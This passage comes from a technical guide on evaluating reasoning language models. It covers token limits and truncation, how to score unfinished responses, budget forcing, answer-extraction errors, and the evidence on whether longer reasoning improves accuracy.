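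The same thing can happen with a much higher limit. One AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. Zeng and colleagues gave it to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The model factored the equation within a few hundred tokens, then used thousands more re-deriving and checking its work. It reached the correct answer, 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, but hit the limit after writing "11" in its final statement of the answer, so the response scored zero.

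An evaluator can prevent this by splitting the generation limit into a reasoning budget and a reserve for the answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and a reserve of 500, for example, the trace has to end by token 7,692. The evaluator can use the pilot to choose the size of the reserve if trace and answer lengths are recorded separately. Even a short final answer can need several hundred tokens, because some models rewrite the full solution after the trace. In another of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the answer to a problem is 6, but the answer section has four steps, each with its own heading.

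### Truncation at a limit of 32,768 tokens

Tests of open reasoning models commonly use a limit of about 32,000 tokens, but whether that is enough depends on the benchmark. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran eight models on five benchmarks with a limit of 32,768. The next table gives Qwen3-8B's average response length with thinking on and off.

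The table also gives the highest truncation rate possible for each average length. A response that hits the limit uses all 32,768 tokens, so the share of truncated responses cannot exceed the average length divided by 32,768. Readers can calculate the same bound for any published table that gives average lengths but no truncation rates.

| Benchmark | Mean tokens, thinking on | Highest possible truncation rate | Mean tokens, thinking off | Highest possible truncation rate |
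|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 16,058 | 49.0% | 5,005 | 15.3% |
| AMC | 10,376 | 31.7% | 2,269 | 6.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9,458 | 28.9% | 1,922 | 5.9% |
| MATH-500 | 5,251 | 16.0% | 1,200 | 3.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4,896 | 14.9% | 1,136 | 3.5% |

The limit leaves the least room on AIME with thinking on, where the average response uses half of it. The actual truncation rates are probably well below these upper bounds. For the two Qwen3 models in the study, at least 92.87% of responses had a readable answer on every benchmark in both modes, so truncation left at most about 7% without one.

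Althoubi recommends reporting the truncation rate separately for each benchmark, because a pooled rate hides the benchmarks where the limit matters. AIME supplied 90 of the study's 1,171 questions. If 30% of AIME responses and 1% of the others hit the limit, the pooled rate would be only 3.2%.

Truncation can be much more common than this. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a limit of about 32,000 tokens on six sets of programming tasks. For several pairings of model and benchmark, the model reached the limit before finishing its trace on more than half of the tasks. The average for Qwen3-8B was 21.4%. OpenReason-7B, a small NVIDIA model, reached the limit before finishing on 27.7% of tasks even on the simplest benchmark, which asks for short functions.

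A model can hit the generation limit even when a task needs only a short answer. Three of the models often did so on a task that asks only which input would make a short program produce a given output. Multiple-choice exams also need only a short answer, so an evaluator should not assume that responses to them will fit within the limit.

Twist and colleagues found that 94% of the traces that used up the limit contained a loop, in which the model repeats the same passage until it runs out of tokens. Among responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer, 99% had no loop. Their test for loops uses only the text. It finds the nearest earlier copy of the trace's last 64 characters and follows the repeating pattern backwards. A trace counts as a loop if the repeated stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles.

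These models always generated the most probable next token. Twist and colleagues note that other ways of choosing tokens might change how often loops occur, so the loop rates they report may not apply to an evaluation that samples at random. Loops are also a reason not to set the limit far higher than necessary. A single loop that runs to 32,768 tokens uses as many tokens as about 113 of Qwen3-8B's ordinary GSM8K responses.

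### Choosing a limit on a calibration sample

Verma recommends setting the limit by experiment on a small sample instead of accepting the default in the evaluation software. The pilot run that estimates the cost can also serve as this sample. The procedure, with one shortcut added at the second step, is as follows:

1. Run the sample once with a limit that is almost certainly high enough. For each response, save the text, the length of the trace and of the answer, and whether it ended on its own or hit the limit.
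2. For each lower limit, such as 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, cut the saved responses at that length and score what remains.
3. Plot accuracy and truncation rate against the limit, and find where accuracy levels off.
4. Pick the lowest limit at which accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of that plateau and few responses are cut off. Set the tolerance before looking at the results.
5. Run the chosen limit on fresh questions and check that both figures hold.

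One long run can replace a separate run for each limit because a model writes from left to right and is not normally given the limit. Its first 1,024 tokens are the same whether generation then stops or continues, apart from random variation between runs. This shortcut fails if the prompt mentions the limit or the provider adjusts the model's effort to fit it. If the provider hides the trace, the evaluator can still use the billed length to see which responses would have been cut off.

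In Verma's first sweep, accuracy at 512 tokens was 1.14 points below accuracy at 1,024, so the lower limit would be acceptable with a tolerance of 1.5 points but not with 1 point. In the second sweep, the average response was about four tokens longer at 1,024, so the lower limit would save almost no compute. The choice matters more for a model with very long traces. Across Zeng and colleagues' four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3.6 Plus averaged 10,678 tokens at the 16K limit and 15,207 at 32K.

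The fifth step guards against a lucky sample. If none of *n* responses hits the limit, the true truncation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 responses and 1% for 300. Picking the lowest limit that looks acceptable also favours limits that did well on the sample by chance.

The result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, benchmark and reasoning mode that the evaluator tested. A small benchmark such as GPQA-Diamond may have no questions to spare for calibration, in which case it is better to start with a generous limit and report how many responses reached it.

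### Four ways to score an unfinished response

Some responses will be cut off at almost any generation limit the compute budget allows. An evaluator can count them as wrong, exclude them from the score, force the model to give a final answer, or allow them more tokens.

Suppose a model attempts 200 four-option questions, and 80 of its responses (40%) hit the limit without giving an answer. Of the 120 that finish, 102 are right. Suppose also that the model would get 48 of the other 80 right without a limit, and 40 right if stopped and made to choose a letter. Its accuracy without a limit is then 150 out of 200, or 75%.

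| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 102 / 200 | 51% |
| Leave out | 102 / 120 | 85% |
| Force an answer | (102 + 40) / 200 | 71% |
| Let every response finish | (102 + 48) / 200 | 75% |

The same responses can thus produce scores 34 points apart. With unlimited room, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 51%, if it missed all 80 unfinished questions, to 91%, if it got them all right. The width of that range always equals the share of unfinished responses. If that share is 1%, the way they are scored can change the result by at most one point. An evaluator who wants to detect a two-point difference between models should therefore keep the share well below 2%.

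**Counting as wrong** underestimates what the model can do with a high enough limit. On a multiple-choice exam, it also gives the model less credit than random guessing would. Guessing on the 80 unfinished questions would get about 20 right and raise the score to 61%. If a share *t* of responses have no answer and each question has *k* options, counting them as wrong lowers the score by *t*/*k* compared with guessing. A model that guessed at random and hit the limit 40% of the time would score 15% on a four-option exam, not 25%.

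Published scores can fall much further below chance. Zeng and colleagues tested several models on GPQA-Diamond with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 2.0%, with an average response of 2,032 tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 5.1%, with an average of 1,973. The same two models scored 83.3% and 93.3% on AIME when they had 32,000 tokens.

Counting unfinished responses as wrong is reasonable when the evaluator wants to know how a model performs in a product that imposes the same limit. It also distorts scores less in programming tests, where a random guess has almost no chance of working. Some scoring software is slightly more lenient. For example, the MMLU-Pro parser picks a random answer for an unfinished response, which gives the response about a one-in-ten chance of being marked correct.

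**Leaving unfinished responses out** usually makes the score too high, because models tend to reach the limit on hard questions. In Twist and colleagues' tests, traces reached the limit far more often on competitive programming than on simple functions. It also means that each model is scored on a different set of questions. Comparing models only on questions they all finished would fix that, but those questions would be easier than the full exam.

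**Forcing an answer** keeps every question in the score and gives the model credit for partial work. The score is usually lower than the model would achieve with a higher generation limit. In Wang, Xue and colleagues' tests, the shortfall was much larger on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU-Pro. Some forced answers are lucky guesses, so the evaluator should report how many answers were forced.

Raising the limit for unfinished answers gives the score closest to what the model would get with no limit, but it uses the most compute. If the evaluator has the unfinished text, the model can continue from where it stopped. This avoids generating the same text twice and gives the result that a higher limit would have given from the start.

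Starting again from scratch can introduce a bias when the model samples its tokens at random. Suppose that a response to a particular question hits the limit with probability *q*. Let *a* be the accuracy of responses short enough to finish and *b* the accuracy of the longer ones when they have enough room. The accuracy with a high limit is then (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*. If the evaluator reruns only the unfinished responses, each long attempt gives way to a fresh one that may be short. Expected accuracy changes by

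*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*).

With *q* = 0.4, *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.60, the rerun raises the score 6 points above what the model would get if every response had the higher limit. The bias disappears if responses to a given question always or never hit the limit, or if long and short responses are equally accurate. Rerunning every question at the higher limit also avoids it.

A higher token limit doesn't help a model that is stuck. The Qwen model that was about to write 117 needed only a few more tokens. But on another problem from the same tests, which asked for every function satisfying a given equation, it was still substituting special values when its 8,192 tokens ran out and was no closer to a solution. A test for loops can identify some of the stuck runs, and the evaluator can then force an answer instead of letting the model repeat itself.

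A sensible approach is to set a limit that very few responses reach, then force an answer from those that do. Also reporting the score with those responses counted as wrong lets readers see how much the scoring method matters.

### Budget forcing

Budget forcing obtains the forced answer during the original run. The model reasons until it finishes or uses up its reasoning budget. If the budget runs out first, the software inserts the marker that ends the trace, and the model then writes its answer. A plain cut stops all generation at the limit, so a model that is still reasoning never writes its answer.

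Zeng and colleagues measured what a plain cut does to Qwen3-4B in thinking mode by lowering the limit from 8,192 tokens to 2,048.

| Benchmark | Limit of 8,192 | Limit of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 59.0% |
| AMC | 72.3% | 32.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 55.4% | 26.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Average | 62.4% | 31.9% |

At the lower limit, 93.3% of responses were cut off, but some still earned marks. On AIME, the average length was 2,048 tokens, so practically every response hit the limit, yet 10% were correct. The scoring software evidently extracted answers from unfinished text there too.

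Zeng and colleagues ran this test to show that their method of training models to reason more briefly does something that cutting responses off cannot. Two versions of Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 61.0% and 62.3% on the same benchmarks, with average responses of about 1,900 and 2,000 tokens. However, their limit was still 8,192 tokens, and both averaged more than 2,048 tokens on AIME. The comparison therefore matches average token use but not the limit.

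Even 8,192 tokens can be too few for the original model. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B averaged 6,457 tokens under that limit and scored 32.8%. It scored 53.1% in the separate test of its thinking mode described earlier. One of the trained versions scored 49.5% with an average of 1,000 tokens. Much of the improvement over 32.8% probably comes from finishing more often rather than from better reasoning.

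Twist and colleagues compare budget forcing with a plain cut more directly, because they used the same total limit of about 32,000 tokens in both conditions. They tried reasoning budgets from zero to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000, and the model could use any tokens left after the reasoning for its answer.

CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA model for programming, solved almost 20 percentage points more tasks with its best reasoning budget than when reasoning freely. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also improved. The larger Qwen models, which seldom reached the generation limit, matched or slightly exceeded their normal scores. OpenReason-7B did best with a budget of zero, so any reasoning lowered its average.

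Budget forcing also reduced the number of tokens generated per correct solution. Llama-R1-8B normally generated about 300,000, because its traces were long and most of its solutions were wrong. With its best budget, it generated about 61,000.

These gains are somewhat optimistic, since Twist and colleagues chose each model's best budget after seeing the scores. An evaluator would have to choose the budget using a calibration sample and might pick a worse one. The tests also covered only small open models on programming tasks.

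Asking the model to be brief is a weaker alternative. When the prompt asked for no more than 8,000 tokens of reasoning, the share of traces longer than that fell substantially for only one of the seven models, OLMo3-7B, from 36% to 22%. Another prompt asked models to consider a few key points briefly instead of reasoning step by step. It reduced the share of tasks on which Qwen3-8B hit the generation limit from 21.4% to 3.6%, with little change in accuracy. But that prompt and a general request to be concise each lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, even though that model had rarely hit the limit without them.

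Budget forcing requires control over generation, which evaluators have with downloadable models but often lack with closed ones. A model can also keep reasoning after the marker instead of giving a short answer. On a multiple-choice exam, the evaluator can prevent this by adding "The answer is" after the marker and allowing only a few more tokens.

### When the answer is there but the software misses it

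A finished response can also score zero because the software fails to find its answer. In a table of scores, this looks the same as truncation, but a higher limit won't fix it.

To measure the effect, Verma generated one set of Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K with a 512-token limit, then scored them with each of three extraction rules.

| Extraction rule | Correct answers out of 1,319 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
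| Take the last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Take the number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Look for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise take the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The third rule did badly because it often matched a step in the middle of the calculation. The second missed some answers that did not directly follow the marker. Truncation cannot explain the 35.78-point spread, because the text was identical in all three cases. The last-number rule scored highest here, but it would fail on a response that ends with a remark about a different number. It would also have extracted "11" as the answer to the AIME problem that the model had solved.

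Extracting answer letters from multiple-choice exams has the same problem. In Althoubi's data, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions until the analysis excluded responses that matched none of the options. An unfinished trace is especially risky to parse because it may mention several options while ruling them out. For a reasoning model, the software should look for a letter only after the trace ends or after an explicit statement such as "the answer is".

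Average response length can help distinguish responses cut off by the token limit from answers the scoring software could not read. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with a 2,048-token limit, GPT-OSS-120B scored 21.6% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its responses averaged 289 tokens, so at most 14% of them can have hit the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.1% on the same questions with an average of 138 tokens, yet it scored 84.8% on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test. The most likely explanation for both MMLU scores is that the software could not read many of the answers.

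An evaluator with access to the responses can check directly by recording whether each one hit the limit and whether the software found an answer.

| | Answer found | No answer found |
|---|---|---|
| **Ended on its own** | Score it | Check the extraction rule and the prompt's instructions on format |
| **Hit the limit** | Check that it is a final answer, not an intermediate step | Force an answer or give more room |

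Serving software normally reports why each response ended, so recording the reason takes no extra work. For answer extraction, Verma advises checking the rule against a hand-labelled sample of responses and using the same rule for every model. The sample should include responses with several candidate answers and some with broken formatting, because rules disagree on these.

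## Whether longer reasoning gives better answers

Once nearly every response finishes and the software can read its answer, an evaluator has to decide how much reasoning to ask for. Published results on this seem to conflict, in large part because researchers use the word "length" for different things. Raising a model's effort setting usually raises its score on hard exams, but the longest responses from any one model are often the least accurate.

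### Three meanings of length

The generation limit affects only the responses that reach it. Natural length is the number of tokens a model writes when nobody tells it how much to reason, and it varies with the question, chance and how well the attempt is going. Imposed length is length that someone deliberately changes through an instruction, an effort setting or training.

To test whether more reasoning produces better answers, evaluators have to impose the reasoning length, so that the questions stay the same while the length changes. The test is still imperfect, because changing the effort setting or training the model further can change how it reasons as well as how long.

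### Hard questions draw longer reasoning

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts responses to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into ten groups by natural length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its third and fourth shortest groups and 44.4% in its longest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking hardly fell, getting 84.4% right in its longest group.

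The groups contain different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that the extra tokens harmed R1. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, measured how strongly response length depends on difficulty. They sampled 20 responses to every GPQA-Diamond question from each of four open models. On the third of the questions that were easiest for the full-size DeepSeek-R1, it averaged 8,100 tokens, compared with 17,900 on the hardest third.

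The pooled figures can be misleading. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question 200 times each, and an evaluator makes it reason for twice as long in half of the attempts.

| Question | Tokens | Attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, shorter reasoning | 500 | 100 | 90% |
| Easy, longer reasoning | 1,000 | 100 | 94% |
| Hard, shorter reasoning | 3,000 | 100 | 30% |
| Hard, longer reasoning | 6,000 | 100 | 40% |

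Longer reasoning improves the score on both questions, by 4 points on one and 10 on the other. But when all 400 responses are pooled, the 200 shortest are right 92% of the time and the 200 longest only 35%, and the correlation between length and correctness is about −0.48. Someone who saw only the pooled data would recommend shorter reasoning, which would lower the score on both questions.

### Comparing responses to the same question

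Comparing several responses to the same question removes this problem. Hassid and colleagues took 20 responses to each question, discarded any that had not finished, and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. Their GPQA-Diamond results follow.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest | Mean tokens, shortest | Mean tokens, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% | 2,790 | 8,763 |
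| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 3,245 | 9,601 |
| QwQ-32B | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% | 5,173 | 12,881 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% | 8,116 | 17,963 |

The longest responses scored 5 to 13 points lower than randomly chosen ones, while the shortest scored only slightly higher, and for DeepSeek-R1 no higher. The shortest response is not always the most accurate on easier material either. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranks ten responses per question by length, and the most accurate rank ranged from the shortest to the fourth-shortest, depending on the model and the mathematics benchmark.

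Difficulty can't explain these gaps, but the model still chose the length of each response itself. A model that makes a wrong turn may run into a contradiction, go back and try again, so that the same mistake makes the response both long and wrong. If so, forcing the model to stop sooner would not fix the mistake. Hassid and colleagues' counts of words such as "wait" and "however" are consistent with this explanation. DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on GPQA-Diamond contained an average of 237 such words, compared with 122 in its correct ones.

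The link between length and accuracy also holds only for certain questions. On the middle third of GPQA-Diamond questions by difficulty, DeepSeek-R1's right answers averaged 10,900 tokens and its wrong ones 16,000. On the hardest third, both averaged 17,900. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for three small Qwen3 models on mathematics, where length made a clear difference only on questions that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

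### Models trained to reason at length

The best-known evidence that long reasoning does harm comes from *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, which tests models on 14 simple tasks such as adding, sorting and finding a median. Phi-4, an ordinary Microsoft model, scored 78.92% with about 379 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, scored 72.23% with about 6,066. Under the study's definition, a model overthinks a task when a more concise model does at least as well. This definition describes wasted reasoning, although other papers also use the word "overthinking" for lost accuracy.

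The same results table contains pairs that point the other way.

| Ordinary model | Accuracy | Tokens | Reasoning model | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 78.92% | 379 | Phi-4-reasoning | 72.23% | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.55% | 292 | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.16% | 3,172 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.74% | 260 | Qwen3-14B | 86.52% | 3,608 |

The smaller Phi model gained almost 16 points. Qwen3-14B gained even more, though it is a newer model and some of its lead is unrelated to reasoning. The drop from Phi-4 to Phi-4-reasoning is therefore evidence about only that pair of models, and the training that lengthened the responses may have changed other behavior too.

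*Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a cleaner comparison that trains each of two base models on the same problems with solutions of different lengths. Longer solutions lowered accuracy in some areas, mostly on easy tasks, and the best length depended on difficulty. Hassid and colleagues similarly trained Qwen-2.5-32B on the shortest, a random or the longest of ten traces for each of 1,000 problems. The resulting models scored 64.8%, 62.5% and 63.7% on GPQA-Diamond. However, their traces averaged 10,845, 11,566 and 12,279 tokens, so the training barely changed the length and the result is weak evidence either way.

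### Effort settings on current models

The most useful evidence for an evaluator working now comes from comparing models' results across effort settings. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models on GPQA-Diamond four times at each setting, using the same prompts. They allowed 128,000 tokens per response, so few responses should have been cut off. The table gives seven of the models. A dash marks a setting that the model lacks or that they did not test.

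| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.6% | 86.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% | 89.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.7% | – | – | 89.4% | – | 91.9% |
| Inkling | 67.4% | 65.3% | 81.2% | 84.3% | – | 87.9% |
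| Kimi K3 | – | 84.2% | – | 91.5% | – | 94.3% |

All seven models did best at the highest setting tested. Their gains over "low" ranged from 2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to almost 23 for Inkling. The eighth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rose from 73.4% to 89.8% at low effort and then gained 0.1 points at high.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling scored slightly lower at "low" than with reasoning off ("none"). This may be because "none" isn't the setting with the least reasoning, since Lei and colleagues found that a model with thinking off often reasons in its visible answer. With 198 questions, gaps of 2 or 3 points could also be chance.

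A model's average score can rise with more reasoning effort even when it does worse on some questions. When Inkling moved from low to medium effort, it solved 21 new questions but failed all four attempts at each of five questions it had solved at low effort. Sun and colleagues caution that random variation between runs can produce such reversals. They also found that, on tasks a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

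Higher reasoning effort helps less when a task is easy for the model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports on identifying the sense of a word in context, a task that resembles a multiple-choice question. Moving from the lowest effort setting to the highest raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.6 points (95.0% to 95.6%) and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's by 7.3, but lowered Grok 4.3's by 0.2. The flat results in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* probably have the same cause. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, which left little to gain, and the higher settings lengthened its responses by only about 8%.

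Some current models get worse with longer reasoning. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of data-analysis tasks for agents, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose with each increase in reasoning effort, from 32.6 to 59.5, while Qwen 3.8 Max's fell from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high. The largest fall is on *CaveBench* (2026), where a model has to recover a sequence of six events from physical observations. Neither test is multiple-choice.

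| Model | Effort | Sequences fully correct | Mean output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 59.5% | 520 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 67.0% | 1,266 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 74.0% | 3,330 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 15.5% | 1,841 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 21.5% | 5,345 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 8.0% | 5,870 |

Gemini's accuracy fell by more than half between medium and high effort, but its responses grew by only 10%, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause. The effort setting must have changed something else about how the model worked.

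"High" effort on one model has no fixed relation to "high" on another, because developers build effort settings in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to respond to effort keywords, Qwen3's budget works by interrupting the reasoning, and Kimi K3's training penalised responses that exceeded a token budget.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

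Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They found no inverse scaling on GSM8K and similar arithmetic benchmarks, so they wrote their own tasks. In one, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange and includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities; the correct answer is always 2.

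The experimenters varied reasoning length in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they set it by requesting a token budget or using an effort setting. In the "natural" version, they sampled five responses per question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. In both versions, Claude Opus 4 got almost everything right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% right when it reasoned longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in the natural version fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest, but it showed no such decline in the controlled version. R1's fall looks like another case in which longer reasoning accompanies errors without causing them, while Claude's drop is better evidence that the reasoning itself does harm.

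Logic-grid puzzles showed a similar contrast. When models chose how long to reason, accuracy fell steeply as their reasoning got longer, whereas asking them to reason longer had mixed effects, and o3 improved on the largest grids. However, the requested budgets changed the actual length only modestly, so the controlled results are a fairly weak test of whether longer reasoning affects accuracy.

### What goes wrong in long reasoning

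Researchers have proposed several explanations for such losses, and they make different predictions.

If longer reasoning hurts because models get distracted, the harm should depend on irrelevant material in the prompt. Results on the fruit questions support this, as do those from a task in which models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study hours, which correlate with grades at 0.73, and more on sleep and stress. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely removed the problem. But distraction doesn't explain every failure on the counting questions. When Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes, o3 did better with more distractors, apparently because the extra text hid the resemblance and kept the model from applying a memorised solution.

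Another explanation is that models reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* gives examples, including one in which Phi-4-reasoning spent 2,891 tokens on a simple mean, became confused while checking its work and gave a wrong answer. If this happened often, stopping a model early should raise its score. Wang, Xue and colleagues' experiment with cut traces, described earlier, directly tests this on multiple-choice exams. Their models scored lower than in full runs at every budget up to 16,000 tokens, so on those exams further reasoning must have corrected more answers than it spoiled.

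A related idea is "underthinking", in which a model drops promising approaches too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong responses contain 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach than correct ones. Both figures come from responses whose length the model set itself, so they can't show whether changing approach causes the errors or happens because the model is stuck.

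Errors may also accumulate over many steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, model this by supposing that each step can go wrong in two ways. With probability *σ* the model sets up the step incorrectly, and with probability *E* it works it out incorrectly. Over *N* steps, accuracy is then roughly proportional to

[(1 − *σ*)(1 − *E*)]^*N*.

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, which lowers *E*, but it also raises the exponent, so an intermediate number of steps is best.

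Wu and colleagues tested this on small GPT-2 models trained to add up lists of numbers, using a control token to set how many additions went into each step and therefore how long the chain was. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, from 96% with 5 steps to 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. A 98.4% chance of getting each step right would be enough to produce the 68%, since 0.984²⁴ is about 0.68.

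Unlike those models, reasoning models can go back and check their work, so an early mistake need not ruin the answer. In a less controlled test, Wu and colleagues collected 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems, and the best length fell from 14 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4 for the 72-billion one. Finding a best length doesn't prove that accumulated errors cause it, however. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length from different assumptions, and *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes it to the limited capacity of a model's attention instead.

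Finally, training on long traces may teach models to produce text that only looks like reasoning. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* favours this explanation. It labelled about 5,000 responses by hand and found that most long ones consisted of repeated checking, self-contradiction, irrelevant exploration or a failure to stop, while about 11% used the extra tokens for helpful intermediate steps. He et al. produced the effect deliberately by rewarding small Qwen3 models for length. Responses kept growing, but later in training more of the growth came with repetition. Rewarding brevity also backfired in the one case they describe in detail, where Qwen3-4B's responses shortened at first, then grew again as its wrong answers became longer. Training can evidently add length without adding useful reasoning, but the gain for Phi-4-mini-reasoning shows that this doesn't always happen.

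Most exam questions contain little irrelevant text, and current models do better on GPQA-Diamond with more reasoning effort. The losses from longer reasoning matter more in tests with long documents or very easy questions.

### Asking for brief reasoning

An evaluator can also shorten reasoning by asking the model to be brief. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 prompts on ordinary models from 2024. The table shows accuracy and mean output tokens for some of them on 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

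| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 42%, 10 tokens | 48%, 8 tokens | 43%, 20 tokens |
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 tokens | 81%, 324 tokens | 74%, 552 tokens |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 tokens | 78%, 227 tokens | 77%, 443 tokens |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79%, 189 tokens | 77%, 173 tokens | 68%, 217 tokens |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 tokens | 77%, 130 tokens | 63%, 304 tokens |

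The instruction "Be concise" cut token use by 20–30% and changed accuracy by at most 3 points, a difference that could be chance on 500 questions. The more unusual instructions cut GPT-4o's token use by about two thirds and lowered its accuracy by 2 points, but they lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 11 points.

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much a model wrote and hardly at all on the style, so nearly all the prompts fell on one curve of accuracy against length. They suggest that each question has a minimum number of tokens below which the model fails and above which it succeeds. Such thresholds correctly separated right from wrong answers more than 90% of the time on these questions. This figure somewhat overstates the support for the idea, because they fitted each threshold to the same answers that it sorts, and a question that a model always or never solves fits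 perfectly whatever the length.

Brevity prompts are riskier with reasoning models. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, these prompts cut Phi-4-reasoning's output by 63%, but its accuracy fell and it still wrote 5.9 times as much as Phi-4. The loss was more serious in Twist and colleagues' programming tests, where Qwen3-32B dropped 17 to 19 points.

Telling a model how many tokens to use works no better. Verma asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning on GSM8K problems within a token budget, and repeated the test with five random seeds.

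| Model | Tokens requested | Tokens used | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Quadrupling the requested length made the reasoning only 70% longer for the smaller model and 42% longer for the larger one. Qwen3-8B exceeded the tightest budget on 82.5% of the problems. Accuracy changed by no more than the variation between seeds, so the tighter request saved tokens without a visible loss of accuracy, though it saved far fewer than requested. GSM8K is easy for both models, and short reasoning might reduce accuracy more on a harder benchmark.

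An evaluator who must keep compute under a fixed maximum should use a generation limit or budget forcing instead of a prompt, as Verma recommends.

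## What happens when only some models are run with chain-of-thought

A generation limit reduces the compute needed for every model in a comparison. An evaluator who still lacks the compute to run chain-of-thought on all of them may run it on a few and score the rest on direct answers. The resulting table mixes the two conditions, so a model can lead a rival that would beat it if both answered the same way. Readers can often work out how misleading such a lead might be, because the error always equals one model's gain from chain-of-thought.

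### Bounding the missing comparison

Write *D* for a model's direct accuracy and *C* for its accuracy with CoT, so that its CoT gain is *g* = *C* − *D*. If model A reasons and model B does not, the measured gap is

*C*(A) − *D*(B) = [*D*(A) − *D*(B)] + *g*(A).

The bracket is the gap with direct answers, so the measured gap differs from it by A's gain. If both models reasoned, B would score *D*(B) + *g*(B), and the gap would be

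*C*(A) − *C*(B) = [*C*(A) − *D*(B)] − *g*(B).

Comparing the models with CoT therefore requires subtracting B's gain from the gap between their scores, but that gain is unknown because nobody ran B with CoT.

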